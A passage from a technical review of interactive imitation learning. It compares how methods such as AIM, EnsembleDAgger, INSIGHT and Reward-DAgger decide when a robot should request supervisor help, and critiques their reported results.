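| Maze: supervisor time | 27.0 minutes | 85.7 minutes | 80.2 minutes |

Ensembles did well in these tasks. The trained policies were equally good in racing and on HalfCheetah, and the gap in the maze nearly disappeared once EnsembleDAgger had a minimum intervention time. All three policies received short lists of measurements instead of camera images, and their supervisors were programs, which are more consistent than people. Small networks are enough for such inputs, so an ensemble takes little compute.

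EnsembleDAgger took much more of the supervisor's time because of its discrepancy rule. A gate that started interventions on doubt alone would not need that rule, but the comparison did not include such a gate.

AIM, Cai and colleagues' method for predicting when the supervisor would step in, begins with two human-gated episodes. Its network then learns to assign a value of −1 to the supervisor's action in each recorded state, and +1 to the robot's action if it differs too much from the supervisor's. It also learns to assign a high value to an action if a high-value action is likely to follow in the next state, so the gate can request help before the robot makes a mistake. Without this forward-looking part, success in simulated driving fell from 82% to 57%.

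In driving, AIM reached 82% with 1,900 labels, close to its supervisor's 84%, while EnsembleDAgger reached 60% with 2,000. In the grid world, AIM reached 63% with 400 labels, while EnsembleDAgger reached 38% with 2,000. The grid world result is more convincing because AIM did better with a fifth of the labels. In driving, AIM used about as many labels as EnsembleDAgger but let the robot drive more than twice as many steps.

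The comparison with human gating was less one-sided. PVP, a human-gated method that learns to avoid actions that lead to takeovers, reached 62% in driving with only 400 labels, but a person would have had to watch all 2,000 of its training steps. Cai and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on the demonstrations each method had collected. AIM's demonstrations were about as useful as PVP's, so AIM had requested help at similarly informative moments.

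AIM doesn't solve the problem of states where more than one action is right. If the robot passes an obstacle on the left and the supervisor would have passed it on the right, AIM's network learns that the robot needs help. The simulated supervisor may have hidden this weakness, because it is a trained network and tends to choose the same side each time.

Its fixed limit is also a simple model of when a person takes over. *Q-OIL* (2026) instead analyses recordings of real interventions and models the decision to step in as a response to the robot's progress over time. If people wait to see whether a robot recovers, simulated supervisors such as Cai and colleagues' are misleading about when human-gated labels begin.

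### Requests from vision-language-action models

Some vision-language-action models produce each movement as a series of tokens, the units that language models use for text, and assign a probability to every possible token. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses these probabilities as a warning signal, so the robot needs only one policy. A small additional network receives the uncertainty of successive tokens and predicts at each step whether the robot should request help. To train this network, an expert can label every step of recorded attempts as "needs help" or "no help", which takes considerable work.

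Tracking uncertainty over time predicted the need for help better than comparing a single value with a threshold, including thresholds from conformal prediction. One likely reason is that a policy may be uncertain only briefly at a fork, until it chooses a side. If it stays uncertain, something is probably wrong. Diff-DAgger separates brief from lasting uncertainty more simply, by requiring several high readings in a row.

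Li and colleagues base Reward-DAgger's gate on the robot's estimated progress instead of the policy's uncertainty. The gate scores progress from 0 to 1 and uses a rank correlation to measure whether it is rising or falling. The correlation is 1 if every reading is higher than the one before and −1 if every reading is lower. Over a short window, the gate requests help if the correlation is strongly negative and progress has fallen by a minimum amount. Readings of 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30 could therefore trigger a request, while 0.600, 0.599, 0.598 and 0.597 would not, even though the correlation is −1 in both cases. Over a longer window, a correlation that is too low indicates that the robot is stuck.

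This gate still works when there are two good routes, because progress rises on either one. Li and colleagues compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and three other monitors on four simulated household tasks, with 150 attempts per task. They scored each gate by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Reward-DAgger's best setting reached at least 96% on every task, and no other method was consistently as good. In the Diff-DAgger paper, Diff-DAgger scored between 75% and 88% on the same measure and the ensemble between 25% and 60%, though on different tasks.

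A gate can easily achieve high balanced accuracy if it can request help late. Failed attempts in these tests run until the time limit, so a timer that requested help whenever an attempt took longer than a normal success would also score well. Li and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the average time of the request, and Reward-DAgger still matched or beat the other methods over most of the range. When requests had to come early, its closest competitor on some tasks was a monitor that measures how unusual the robot's observations are.

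The comparison with ThriftyDAgger was somewhat uneven. Li and colleagues chose Reward-DAgger's settings from 3,600 combinations but varied only one threshold parameter for the other methods. They did test the chosen settings on separate attempts. ThriftyDAgger's ensemble and risk network were also taken after three rounds of training, so they may no longer have matched the policy whose attempts they were used to assess.

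Reward-DAgger also runs a model with about four billion weights alongside the robot policy to estimate progress. This still takes less compute than running five policies of that size.
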